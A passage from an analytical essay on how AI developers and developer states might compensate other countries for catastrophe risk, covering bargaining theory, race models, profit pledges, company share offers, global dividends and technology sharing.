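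The calculation assumes that everyone knows how much each country would suffer. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) examines a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement when each party alone knows what the decision is worth to it. If these values are independent, the chance that the parties agree to a worthwhile proposal falls toward zero as their number grows.

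Suppose the project would harm each country by either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and would earn the developer 0.8 per country. The average harm is 0.5, so with many countries the project is almost certainly worthwhile. But a country that would suffer no harm can claim a harm of 1. If the developer pays every country 1, it loses money. If it offers less, any country that would be harmed refuses, and the chance that none of ten countries would be harmed is 1 in 1,024. Cleverer schemes do better in small groups, but in a large group one country's claim hardly changes the chance of a deal, so the country risks almost nothing by exaggerating.

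The assumption of independent values fits AI badly. Extinction would kill everyone, and its probability is the same for every country, so most of what Kenya would learn about its own danger also applies to Peru. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) examines this kind of case, using chemicals that damage the ozone layer as its example. If the parties' estimates of harm are related, a mediator can check each claim against the others. Large groups can then reach the efficient outcome, even when payments cannot be negative.

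The scheme that achieves this is hard to imagine in practice. It pays parties with high claims only if everyone makes a high claim, so governments would have a reason to agree on their claims beforehand. A standard tariff uses the same insight more simply. An expert panel could estimate the risk once, and the developer could then pay each country according to its population, so no government could raise its own payment by exaggerating. But a country that sincerely wanted more could still veto, and the developer could not get around the veto by exempting that country from the risk of extinction.

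Majority voting removes each country's veto, but it can leave the minority harmed and uncompensated. If the harm of 60 falls equally on 190 countries, a developer could win a vote by compensating 96 of them, which costs about 30, and give the other 94 nothing.

The developer might not even have to pay that much. Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that an outsider can buy a committee's decision at no cost if it can reward decisive votes differently from others. Suppose a project would cost each of three countries 20. The developer promises 21 to any country whose yes vote is decisive, and a token sum for any other yes vote. If a country's vote would be decisive, it gains 21 and loses 20 by voting yes. If its vote would not be decisive, it gains the token sum by voting yes and doesn't affect the outcome. All three therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive. The developer pays only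 three token sums for a project that does 60 of harm.

The trick works only if the developer can see how each country voted and the countries trust its promise. It would be harder with a secret ballot, or if voters disliked supporting a bad project whatever the outcome. A safer rule would require a majority vote, pay every country the same amount per person, including those that voted no, and ban separate deals.

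### Private information about harm and gain

Even if all the outsiders negotiated as a single bloc, the developer would understate its gain and the bloc would overstate its harm, so a worthwhile deal could fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can rule this out. Their proof covers a buyer and a seller of one indivisible thing, which here is consent to the project. It assumes that each side knows only its own value, that the two values are independent and their possible ranges overlap, that both sides are risk-neutral, that either can walk away, and that no third party subsidises them.

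Suppose the gain and the harm are each equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Even under the best possible procedure, the parties reach a deal only when the gain exceeds the harm by at least 25. In one such procedure, each side names a price at the same time, and if the developer offers more than the bloc asks, it pays the average of the two prices.

A developer that gains 100 will then offer 75, and a bloc that loses 60 will ask for 65, so they settle at 70. If the bloc would lose 80, it asks for about 78 and the deal fails, although it would have created a net gain of 20. Over all possible cases, 44% of worthwhile deals fail. These are the deals with the least to gain, so the parties lose 16% of the total possible gain. Mailath and Postlewaite found a much worse result in large groups, where deals almost certainly fail.

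Merging countries into blocs does not solve this problem, because it arises even with only two parties, and voting inside a bloc does not make the developer more honest. A standard tariff would help more. With a fixed price of 50, the parties in this example would still capture 75% of the possible gain, and neither could improve the terms by lying. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that a fixed price loses at most half of the gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Čopič and Ponsatí (2015), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, proved that the best procedures that work whatever the two sides know are equivalent to posted prices, sometimes chosen at random. But the price has to be roughly right, because a bloc that would lose 60 will refuse 50, however much the developer gains.

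The theorem also assumes that each side knows what a deal is worth to it, which is doubtful for AI. A developer has test results that bear on how much danger outsiders face, so outsiders might reasonably take an unusually generous offer as a sign that the developer has seen something alarming. Independent testing before the talks would reduce this problem, but a better bargaining procedure would not.

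### Threats made in order to be paid

Payments for acquiescence also give countries a reason to acquire the power to obstruct. A country without leverage might spend 1 to gain the ability to obstruct the developer, where obstruction would cost the developer 10 and the country 2. It could then collect a payment of 4, for a net gain of 3. The developer might respond by spending 2 on alternative suppliers, which would reduce its loss from obstruction to 4 and the payment to 1. Together they would have spent 3 on changing the payment, with no effect on the danger.

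A government could also start its own reckless AI programme in the hope of being paid to stop, which would add to the risk at least until the payment arrived. This plan depends on the developer believing the threat and expecting few others to copy it. A developer that has paid one such government may soon face similar threats from several more, so it has good reason to refuse the first.

A standard payment rate based on population at a past date removes most of the reward for gaining leverage, because new leverage would not raise a country's payment. It works less well on countries that already have leverage, since they can reject the standard rate and demand more. Blocs could stop their members from making private threats, but a bloc can also make a bigger threat than any of its members. Voting does little to prevent such threats, because a country can close its market without anyone's permission.

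### What changes when several developers compete

A developer state can sell only its own restraint and can compensate others only for the risks it creates. Suppose the United States and China each have a project worth 100. Either project alone would cause 60 in harm to other countries, and both together would cause 70, because most of the danger comes from the first system of its kind. If the American project will go ahead regardless, the Chinese project adds only 10 in harm, so a payment of 10 would cover it. The United States can make the same argument about China. If the other countries negotiate with each separately and accept this reasoning, they receive 20 for 70 in harm. They would do better to negotiate with both together, or to charge each for half of the total harm.

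Competition can also increase the outsiders' leverage. A delay that would cost a developer 10 if it had no rivals might cost it 40 if a rival pulled ahead in the meantime. The payment for not obstructing would then rise from 4 to 19, and the rival might pay the outsiders to obstruct. So countries that control something the developers need could earn more from a race, while everyone else would find it harder to hold any one developer responsible for the risk.

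It might seem that the developers' own fear of a catastrophe would hold the race back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not, however large the catastrophe. Tan's model has two rivals who are both close to deploying artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that humans can. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are

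leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

where V is the value of a safe system, π is the probability that it is safe, D is what a catastrophe would cost each of them, I is the leader's investment and S is the follower's share of the prize. A rival deploys as soon as leading is at least as good as following. Both of them suffer the catastrophe, so the term with D is the same on both sides and cancels. The leader deploys once V reaches

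V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose the system is 90% likely to be safe, the investment is 9, each rival would lose 900 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything. Each rival is then willing to deploy once the system is worth 10. After counting its own expected loss from a catastrophe, though, it would break even only if the system were worth 110. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe doubles, the break-even value rises to 210, but the rivals still deploy at 10.

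In the original example, a planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait until the system was worth 210. Tan's planner leaves out the four-fifths of humanity who live outside the United States and China. Counting them equally would multiply the total loss by five and raise the threshold to 1,010.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out in Tan's model because if one rival holds back, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster, so waiting makes nobody safer. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike first can expect the peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. If AI rivals could also expect restraint to last, the size of the catastrophe would matter to them too. Tan describes a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, set before the race begins, in which both sides can stick to safe development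 if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's result is therefore better evidence about the last stage of a race without an agreement than about whether an agreement could work.

The result also depends on assuming that the two rivals are identical, neutral towards risk and equally exposed to the catastrophe, and that in the main case the loser gets almost nothing. Tan argues that the cancellation would still hold with more rivals, but leaves unequal exposure to later work. If each rival believes that its own system is safer than the other's, the size of the catastrophe affects their decisions again and makes both deploy sooner, because each thinks it is protecting the world from the other.

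The same equations show which payments to non-developer states could slow a race. A charge of 90 on whoever deploys first would raise the threshold from 10 to 110. If both rivals owed 90 regardless of who deployed, the charge would cancel out, as the catastrophe does. If only one of them signed the agreement, the other would still deploy at 10.

Sharing the prize slows the race much more if the share goes to the losing rival than if it goes to non-developer states. If the winner had to give half the prize to non-developer states, the threshold would rise only to 20, because the losing rival would still get nothing. If about 48% went to the losing rival, the threshold would rise to 210, the level that is best for the two rivals together. An agreement that compensates the rest of the world therefore does little to slow the race unless the developer states also agree on what the loser gets.

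## Paying in money: profit pledges and company shares

No AI company has the cash to pay in advance for even a 1% risk of catastrophe. Most proposals therefore call for payment out of later earnings from AI, through either a promise of future profits or company shares.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the best-known profit pledge. A company that signed the clause would bind itself to give away part of its profits if AI made it richer than any company in history. A windfall starts at a pre-tax profit of about 1% of world economic output, so the threshold rises as the world economy grows. Today it is roughly $1.2 trillion a year.

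The rates rise in steps, like income tax rates. In the worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. All amounts are in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
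| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488 billion |

The company pays just under a tenth of its profit. That comes to $49 each for the year when split equally among 10 billion people, or about $70 in today's money. In a country where people consume $2,000 a year, the price of a 1% risk spread over 40 years was $60 to $90 a year, so a clause that paid this much every year for decades could roughly compensate people there. It would fall well short in richer countries, and would fall short everywhere if the risk were 5% to 10%, the middle of surveyed opinion.

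A profit pledge would pay almost nothing at today's profits. A company that earned $150 billion this year would owe 1% of the top $30 billion or so, which is about $300 million, or four cents for each person alive.

People would bear the danger while the company built and released its systems, but any payment would come later. If AI never becomes very powerful, there may be neither a windfall nor a catastrophe, so the lack of payment would matter less. But AI could be dangerous without being profitable. Competition could hold prices down, or a government could use the systems mainly for military purposes. The clause would then pay people little for the risk they had borne.

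The thresholds also apply to each company separately. One company with profits of 9% of world output would owe about 1.6% of world output. Ten companies with profits of 0.9% each would have the same combined profit but owe a total of 0.08%, a twentieth as much. A contract meant to compensate for risk should therefore add up all the developers' profits before applying the rates.

O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American company law allows directors to sign such a clause, because a windfall is so unlikely that the expected cost is low. But a low expected cost to the company also means few expected dollars for the recipients, so the clause is weak compensation. As AI companies grow and a windfall looks more likely, the promise becomes more valuable, and directors have more reason to refuse it.

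They left open who would receive the money. The company would sign its contract with a distributor, a separate body that would pass the money on. They thought a worldwide scheme was a sensible default but did not settle whether each country should get an equal share, whether shares should be proportional to population, or whether poorer countries should get more. Their options for giving people a voice included electing some of the decision-makers and letting individuals challenge the fund's management in court. A non-developer state would want both, because it would not be a party to the contract.

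No AI company has publicly signed a Windfall Clause in the six years since it was proposed. The closest equivalent was OpenAI's rule that its first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they put in, which O'Keefe and colleagues mentioned as a possible model. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### The share offers of 2026

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggested that a company could hand over shares instead of cash once its profits or market value passed a set level. Anthropic's offer of October 2026 resembles this version. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, such as workers who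 lose out to AI.

According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic reported eight days later, in its filing for a stock market listing, that it had already transferred 846,840,960 non-voting shares to the fund. The filing did not mention a stockholder vote, and it made the rule for later additions stricter. The share price must close above each milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days. The milestones are based on the price at which the shares first went on sale. That price was $83 according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), so the first three milestones are about $125, $187 and $280.

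The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. Until the board approves some other arrangement, the board decides what the fund pays out and to whom. While the fund holds the shares, they do not count as outstanding for accounting purposes. In economic terms, Anthropic has set the shares aside but will not have paid anybody until the shares, or the money from selling them, go to someone outside the company.

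OpenAI's plan is less definite. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first published in April, is a collection of policy ideas that includes a Public Wealth Fund. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth by investing in AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI wrote mostly about the United States but added that the solutions "must ultimately be global".

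The version that reached the White House would give company shares to the US. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a US fund. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI might donate a stake of 1% to 5% and that talks with officials had gone on for over a year. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted in June that there was no legal mechanism for such a stake.

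At the $850 billion valuation in Stan's headline, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $125 per American. The half that Senator Bernie Sanders has demanded would be worth about $1,250 per American. Neither plan would pay people in other countries, such as Kenya or Peru.

Elon Musk made the third offer. He runs SpaceX, which has an AI division that competes with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), Musk promised to give one SpaceX share "to every kid in America" in 2027.

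| Offer | Who receives | Who controls the money | When it pays | What the company asks in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause (proposal) | Undecided, ideally worldwide | A separate distributor | When one company's profit passes 0.1% of world output, mostly above 1% | Nothing |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Undecided | Anthropic's board, for now | When the board chooses | Nothing |
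| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (proposal) | American citizens in the version under discussion | Unsettled | No date | Nothing stated |
| SpaceX shares (promise) | American children | The children or their guardians, once they own the shares | 2027 | Nothing stated |

All of these are gifts by the definitions used so far, because none of the companies has asked another country to accept a risk or offered to take fewer risks itself. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, report that the companies justify their plans by the harm AI could do to jobs and livelihoods. Paying later makes sense for that harm, because a person who loses a job to AI can still spend a dividend, but it doesn't make sense for extinction, which would leave no one to spend it.

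A gift can still buy goodwill. A critic argues in *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* that Altman's idea is meant to ward off a backlash and win favour with the Trump administration, and that 5% is far too little to cover the damage if AI is as powerful as its makers expect. Whatever the motive, the pattern of payment fits the bargaining example, in which outsiders are paid for their power to obstruct and not for the harm they suffer. The US government can tax, regulate or even take over an American AI company, and American voters choose that government. Bolivia can do none of this, and only Anthropic's fund could include Bolivians among its recipients.

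### What a 5% stake is worth

At the offer price of $83, the shares in Anthropic's fund were worth about $70 billion. Each $10 increase in the share price adds about $8.5 billion to the fund's value, or roughly a dollar for each person alive. 5% of a company worth $1.75 trillion would be about $87 billion, or $11 per person.

In the country that consumes $2,000 per person, the price of accepting a 1% risk was $2,400 to $3,600 per person. At that rate, a single payment of $11 covers a risk of between about 1 in 33,000 and 1 in 22,000. The lowest estimate of the price of a 1% risk in the same country was $450, and $11 is less than a fortieth of that.

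Paying only the poorest people would help, but not enough. If the whole $87 billion went to the poorest billion people, each would get $87. Someone who consumes $700 a year would need $840 to $1,260 to accept a 1% risk, so the payment would cover 7% to 10% of that amount, and everybody else would get nothing.

A larger share of one company would not be enough either. All of Anthropic, at $1.75 trillion, would be worth $213 per person, less than a twentieth of the $38 trillion to $58 trillion needed outside the United States and China. If the share price passed the first three milestones and the board added 2% each time, the fund would hold about 11% of a company worth around $5 trillion, or $67 for each person alive. That would still be a small fraction of the amount needed, and the fund would reach that size only after investors had come to expect far more from AI.

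The milestones are also the wrong measure if the fund is meant to compensate for danger, because the fund grows when Anthropic becomes more valuable, whether or not its systems have become safer. A company would give away more if its share price doubled, even if the risk had doubled too, and might give away less if it halved the risk by delaying a product. A payment that rose with an outside estimate of the risk would give the company a reason to reduce that risk.

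A country can also own a valuable stake and receive little money from it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the nonprofit that controls OpenAI made about $41 million in grants in 2025. This is 0.025% of the value of its holdings, or half a cent for each person alive. The restructuring had only just finished, so one year's grants are a poor guide to what the foundation will give later. But a fund's headline value doesn't guarantee any payments, so a country that accepts a share of a fund as payment should ask for a minimum yearly payout.

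### Letting the rest of the world buy in

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a different use of shares. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence, and people and governments all over the world would buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them or force foreigners to sell. Foreign governments, even rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Shareholders would get part of the profits and a vote on how the company is run.

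Bostrom's main argument for this plan is that it relies on rules that already exist. Courts, stock exchanges and company boards have long experience of protecting shareholders, while a new international body for AI would take years to set up and might not work. Wide ownership would also discourage governments from breaking the rules, because rich and powerful people in many countries would lose money if one did. How far foreign owners could rely on this depends on whether promises are kept. The plan is also attractive because current AI companies and their investors might agree to it, whereas they would probably resist a project run by the United Nations.

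Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a project owned by the American state. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates that the coefficient for world share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AI and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be 0.96, because 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it.

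The difference is real but not very informative, because the first figure is Bostrom's own estimate from general wealth data and both are near the top of the scale. Someone in rural Chad who owns no shares would have no stake either way. Bostrom adds that taxes on profits and dividends would spread the gains further, but most of that money would go to governments whose citizens own a lot of shares.

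If a company divides a fraction s of its shares equally among everyone and existing investors keep the rest, the Gini coefficient of ownership falls from G to (1 − s) × G. A 5% gift would lower it from 0.91 to 0.86. Halving it would require giving away half the company.

The obvious objection to open investment is that the poorest people can't afford to buy shares. Suppose a country has 50 million people, about 0.6% of the world's population, who each consume $2,000 a year. If Anthropic were worth $1.75 trillion, a stake proportional to the country's population would cost $10.7 billion, or $213 a person. That is more than a tenth of what each person consumes in a year, for shares in a single company that might lose to a competitor.

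Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would plausibly have even less under the realistic alternatives, an American government project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on behalf of these people and let them vote on how to use the shares.

This is a reasonable defence of open investment as a way to run AI companies, but open investment isn't compensation, because a person who pays $83 for a share worth $83 has received nothing for bearing the risk. The right to buy is valuable only if the shares are underpriced given what they will earn, and a country that believes they are can already buy shares in publicly traded AI companies. To compensate other countries, the company or its government would have to give them shares or sell them shares at a discount. For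 instance, a 50% discount on $10.7 billion of shares would be a payment of about $5.3 billion, or $107 per person.

A country that buys newly issued shares also helps to finance the risk. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November and intended to spend it on general corporate purposes, including computing power. If the country buys from an existing shareholder instead, the company gets none of the money, though demand for its shares still makes it easier for the company to raise more.

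Shares in AI companies do give a government a hedge against being left behind economically. If AI makes its owners rich while workers elsewhere lose income, the shares can offset some of the government's losses. They don't protect it against a catastrophe, which would make the shares worthless and might leave nobody to collect on them.

### How much say a share gives

Bostrom's plan offers votes as well as profits, and a country that wants less risk might value the votes more than the money. But a shareholder's votes may have little influence in practice. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Holders of ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%, so a foreign government that bought a tenth of those shares would have about 5% of the votes.

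Those votes couldn't elect any director against the founders' wishes. Zinner explains that the general vote, in which the founders hold a majority, fills three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose existing members choose new ones, elects the other four directors. Anthropic designed this structure partly to protect its safety mission from investors who care only about profit, and it may do so, but it is just as effective at shutting out investors who want more caution.

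The shares in the Public Benefit Fund have no vote while the fund holds them. Shares of this class generally become ordinary voting shares when they pass to an unconnected owner, so a foundation in Nairobi that received some would probably gain a vote, within the same 49.9%.

Bostrom imagines a single AI company with several classes of shares that carry different voting power. Anyone in the world could buy shares with one vote each. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with ten votes, and the company could reserve shares with a thousand votes for founders and a few key parties. The ten-vote shares would reward restraint, since a government would have to accept limits on its own AI development before its citizens could buy them. This would suit countries with AI programmes to limit, such as China or France, better than Peru, which has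 nothing to give up.

### Whether owners would want caution

Bostrom sees it as an advantage that shareholders have a reason to defend the company, but this is also a danger for a country exposed to the risk. A government whose pension fund holds billions of dollars in AI shares would lose money if regulators delayed a product, so it might oppose a safety rule it would otherwise have supported, even if the developer never asked it to.

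The size of this effect depends on what people stand to lose. Someone with $11 in AI shares and a life to protect has no financial reason to prefer a more dangerous product, but a minister or fund manager with a large personal holding might. Spreading the shares thinly across the population would be safer than placing them with officials, and selling them to invest in a broad range of companies would be safer still. Anthropic's fund can sell its shares, and OpenAI's proposed fund would hold diversified investments from the start.

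Shared ownership might do more good between rivals, since each would get part of the prize if the other won. In Tan's example, if the United States and China each held 20% of the other's project, the limit Bostrom suggests, the value at which they would deploy would rise from 10 to about 17. That is still far below the 210 that would be best for both together. Bostrom also expects shareholding to reduce rivals' urgency only slightly, and accepts that it would not currently persuade them to abandon their own projects.

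### A dividend for everyone alive

Payments could go to individuals instead of governments or charities. A global dividend would pay every person in the world the same amount, as some of the American plans would do for Americans. The poorest people, who cannot buy shares, would still be paid, and governments could not keep money meant for their people. An equal payment also does the most good where incomes are lowest.

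The difficulty is the size of the fund it would need. In the country that consumes $2,000 a head, the price of a 1% risk is $60 to $90 per person a year. Paying that to 8.2 billion people would cost $490 billion to $740 billion a year. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would have to hold $12 trillion to $18 trillion. If all of that came from 5% stakes, the companies would have to be worth $250 trillion to $370 trillion, far more than all the world's listed companies today. A fund with $87 billion could pay each person about 43 cents a year.

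If AI makes the world economy several times larger, as some of its developers expect, a 5% stake might pay a meaningful dividend. But people would also be richer and would put a higher price on their lives, so they would need a larger payment. A fixed percentage of the companies would keep up only if the companies grew at least as fast as everyone else's income.

Work on how to organise such payments is at an early stage. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible distributors for windfall profits and called one of them the Windfall Trust. A nonprofit of that name now studies economic policy for AI. In August 2026 it was among 14 projects that shared $1 million in grants, which OpenAI announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The Windfall Trust will use its grant to expand working groups in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Latin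 America, and to start an international group on how countries could prepare and coordinate. Results are due in 2027. None of the regional groups is in Africa or Asia, home to more than three quarters of the people who would receive an equal global dividend.

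## Paying in technology: access, computing power and a say in decisions

Technology can be worth far more to the receiving country than it costs the developer to provide, so it could compensate people more cheaply than cash. In the country that consumes $2,000 a head, the price of a 1% risk was $60 to $90 per person a year. Suppose an AI service costs its developer $10 per user a year and raises each user's annual income by $60. Providing it to all 50 million people would cost $500 million a year and reach the bottom of that range. The same compensation in cash would cost $3 billion a year.

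No developer state has offered anything on that scale. The most valuable systems also tend to be the most dangerous to hand over, so a developer that offers technology as compensation has to decide how much control over it to keep.

### What a developer state can give

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might offer other countries in return for AI agreements, lists several ways to share a model without giving up control of it. One is to share a narrow model, built for healthcare or managing supply chains, which is easier to test than a general one. Another is to share a general model one to three generations behind the newest.

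The value of the gift depends largely on which generation of model is given. Suppose each generation is worth $20 a year more to a user than the last, and the newest is worth $80. Anyone can download a model two generations old, worth $40, for free. Giving the newest model then adds $40 a year, giving the one before it adds $20, and giving anything older adds nothing. An old model is fairly safe to share because people everywhere already have something like it, but for the same reason it makes a poor payment. The exception, according to the essay, is that if the United States closed off its frontier development, even an older model might be better than anything the public could otherwise get.

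The developer must also choose between providing a service and handing over a copy. With a service, people use the model over the internet while it runs on the developer's computers. The developer can filter questions and answers, watch for misuse, limit the speed and end access at any time. With a copy, the recipient gets the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it work, and runs the model on its own machines. Nobody abroad can then switch the model off or read the questions that, for example, the recipient's health ministry asks it.

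Anyone who holds a copy of an AI model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and thieves can steal the copy. If 50 governments each held a copy, and each had an independent 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 64%.

Computing power raises a similar problem because the same chips can often both run existing models and train stronger ones, though training a frontier model takes far more of them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* treats monitored computing power for running models as a realistic gift, but warns that the United States could lose its lead if it shares scarce computing power with states that want to build stronger models. If a Kenyan agency rents time in a data centre in Virginia, the owner can restrict the agency to running approved models. Once the chips are in Nairobi, enforcing that limit requires inspectors, or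 future chips designed to block large training runs.

There is little computing power outside the developer states. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. That leaves about 5% for the other countries, which have nearly three quarters of the world's people.

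A developer state can also offer other countries a role in decisions. The essay's examples range from places on an ethics commission and regular briefings to participation in safety research, the right to add tests for new models, and a say in whether and when to use a system. These roles need not involve ownership, unlike the voting shares that some companies might sell. For a country that fears a catastrophe, the right to delay a release until independent testers have finished could be worth more than any service, because it would reduce the risk.

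### Benefit sharing and power sharing

*Sharing the AI Windfall* divides these gifts by their effect on the balance of power. Benefit sharing gives the recipient something useful without greatly changing its power relative to the giver, while power sharing strengthens the recipient enough to change that balance. The essay describes the line between them as fuzzy. Money is normally a benefit, for example, but a large, irrevocable share of AI profits could make its owner powerful.

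| Gift | How fast the giver can take it back | Danger it could spread | Usual type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored service, older model | At once | Low | Benefit sharing |
| Monitored service, newest model | At once | Moderate, if the filters fail | Benefit sharing |
| Copy of an older model | Never | Low if similar models are already public | Benefit sharing |
| Copy of the newest model | Never | High | Power sharing |
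| Computing power in the giver's country | At once | Low if limited to running models | Benefit sharing |
| Enough chips in the recipient's country to train frontier models | Only by cutting off repairs and replacements | High | Power sharing |
| Advisory seat | At the next meeting | None | Benefit sharing |
| Binding vote on releases | Only by breaking the agreement | None directly | Power sharing |

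For general-purpose AI, the gifts that are safest for the giver are mostly the easiest to take back, so a recipient should value them less. If it expects a service to last five years instead of 40, it should count only five years of benefits, even though, when the service ends, it can't undo the extinction risk it accepted.

Other technology avoids this trade-off. A developer cannot take back a nurse's training, a new malaria drug or a power line, and none of them would help anyone build a dangerous AI system. Jones found that longer lives could compensate for risks that extra consumption could not, so medical technology looks especially promising. A binding vote is also hard to take back and does not spread dangerous capabilities, though it somewhat limits the developer's freedom to act.

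The kind of gift a country can expect depends on what it could refuse to do. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States might need to share power if it wanted China to stop its most advanced AI development. Otherwise, China would have to trust the United States not to keep control of a decisive technology and leave China with little. Chad has no advanced AI programme to give up and little power to obstruct anyone else's. A developer that only wants Chad not to object would probably offer it a monitored service, if anything.

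### How a payment can add to the danger

Giving away powerful AI can increase the risk that the gift is meant to compensate for. A recipient might use the technology to start its own frontier programme, or lose control of it to terrorists. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that sharing technology with both peaceful and harmful uses could speed up dangerous development elsewhere, especially if the recipient broke the agreement.

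Even a very small increase in risk can outweigh a large gift. Suppose a copy of a frontier model is worth $1,000 to each person in a country of 50 million, or $50 billion in all. By the earlier estimate, people outside the United States and China would need $38 trillion to $58 trillion to accept a 1% risk. The copy would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the risk of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 100,000. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the calculation can't show that any particular copy is harmful, but it does mean that a developer would need unusually good evidence to call one harmless.

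The harm also reaches people who don't get the benefit. If Kenya received the copy, Kenyans would get the whole benefit while Peruvians bore part of the added danger. Peru would then have a claim to more compensation than before, part of it from Kenya.

Some gifts would reduce the danger instead. The essay suggests sharing technology that favours defenders, such as better protection against biological weapons and help with computer security. But even defensive tools can do harm. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that AI models that find software flaws could make systems more resilient, if their owners fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. A country with few security engineers might learn of thousands of flaws and repair only a few.

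The *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) combines redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. The combination is sensible, but those measures limit the transfers, and the limits would apply to the most powerful systems, which many governments particularly want.

### Dependence on the giver

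If the giver keeps control, the main danger for the recipient is dependence. According to Uppsala University (2026), a state that adopts foreign frontier AI risks having its service restricted, its data stolen and the best capabilities selectively withheld. It also loses control over which values the systems embody. A state that limits its use of foreign AI to avoid this could fall irreversibly behind, economically and militarily.

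Dependence would also reduce how much a country could later be paid for not obstructing the developer. In the earlier bargaining example, the outsiders could make the developer lose 10 at a cost of 2 to themselves, so the developer paid them 4, half the difference. Now suppose they rely on a free service worth 6 a year, which the developer would withdraw if they obstructed it. Obstruction would then cost them 8, and the payment would fall to 1, or to zero if the service were worth 8 or more. The developer could recover part of the cost of the free service through these lower payments.

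Some governments have already drawn this lesson. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The German Marshall Fund says Europe's dependence on American frontier AI gives Brussels a new incentive to seek technological sovereignty, and it expects similar conflicts as more advanced models come out. A hospital that relies on a model would lose access even if there were good safety reasons for restricting it.

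Uppsala University and the Paris Peace Forum recommend that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, data and skilled people to build their own competitive models. The Paris Peace Forum points to more than €20 billion of planned European computing capacity. Pooling would reduce dependence, but it would also create another frontier developer, whose systems might add to the danger for countries outside the partnership. Few of the poorest countries have much to contribute to a pool.

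### What China, the United States and the United Nations offer

China has made the most visible offer. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and the safe and fair development of AI. Eight more countries joined within weeks, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Kenya, Pakistan, Brazil and South Africa are members, and any state may join.

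The next day, Xi (2026) made concrete promises in a speech at the World AI Conference. He said China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. It would also work with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to set up centres for applying AI, and let 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. Xi named no sum of money and did not promise computing power or access to a frontier model.

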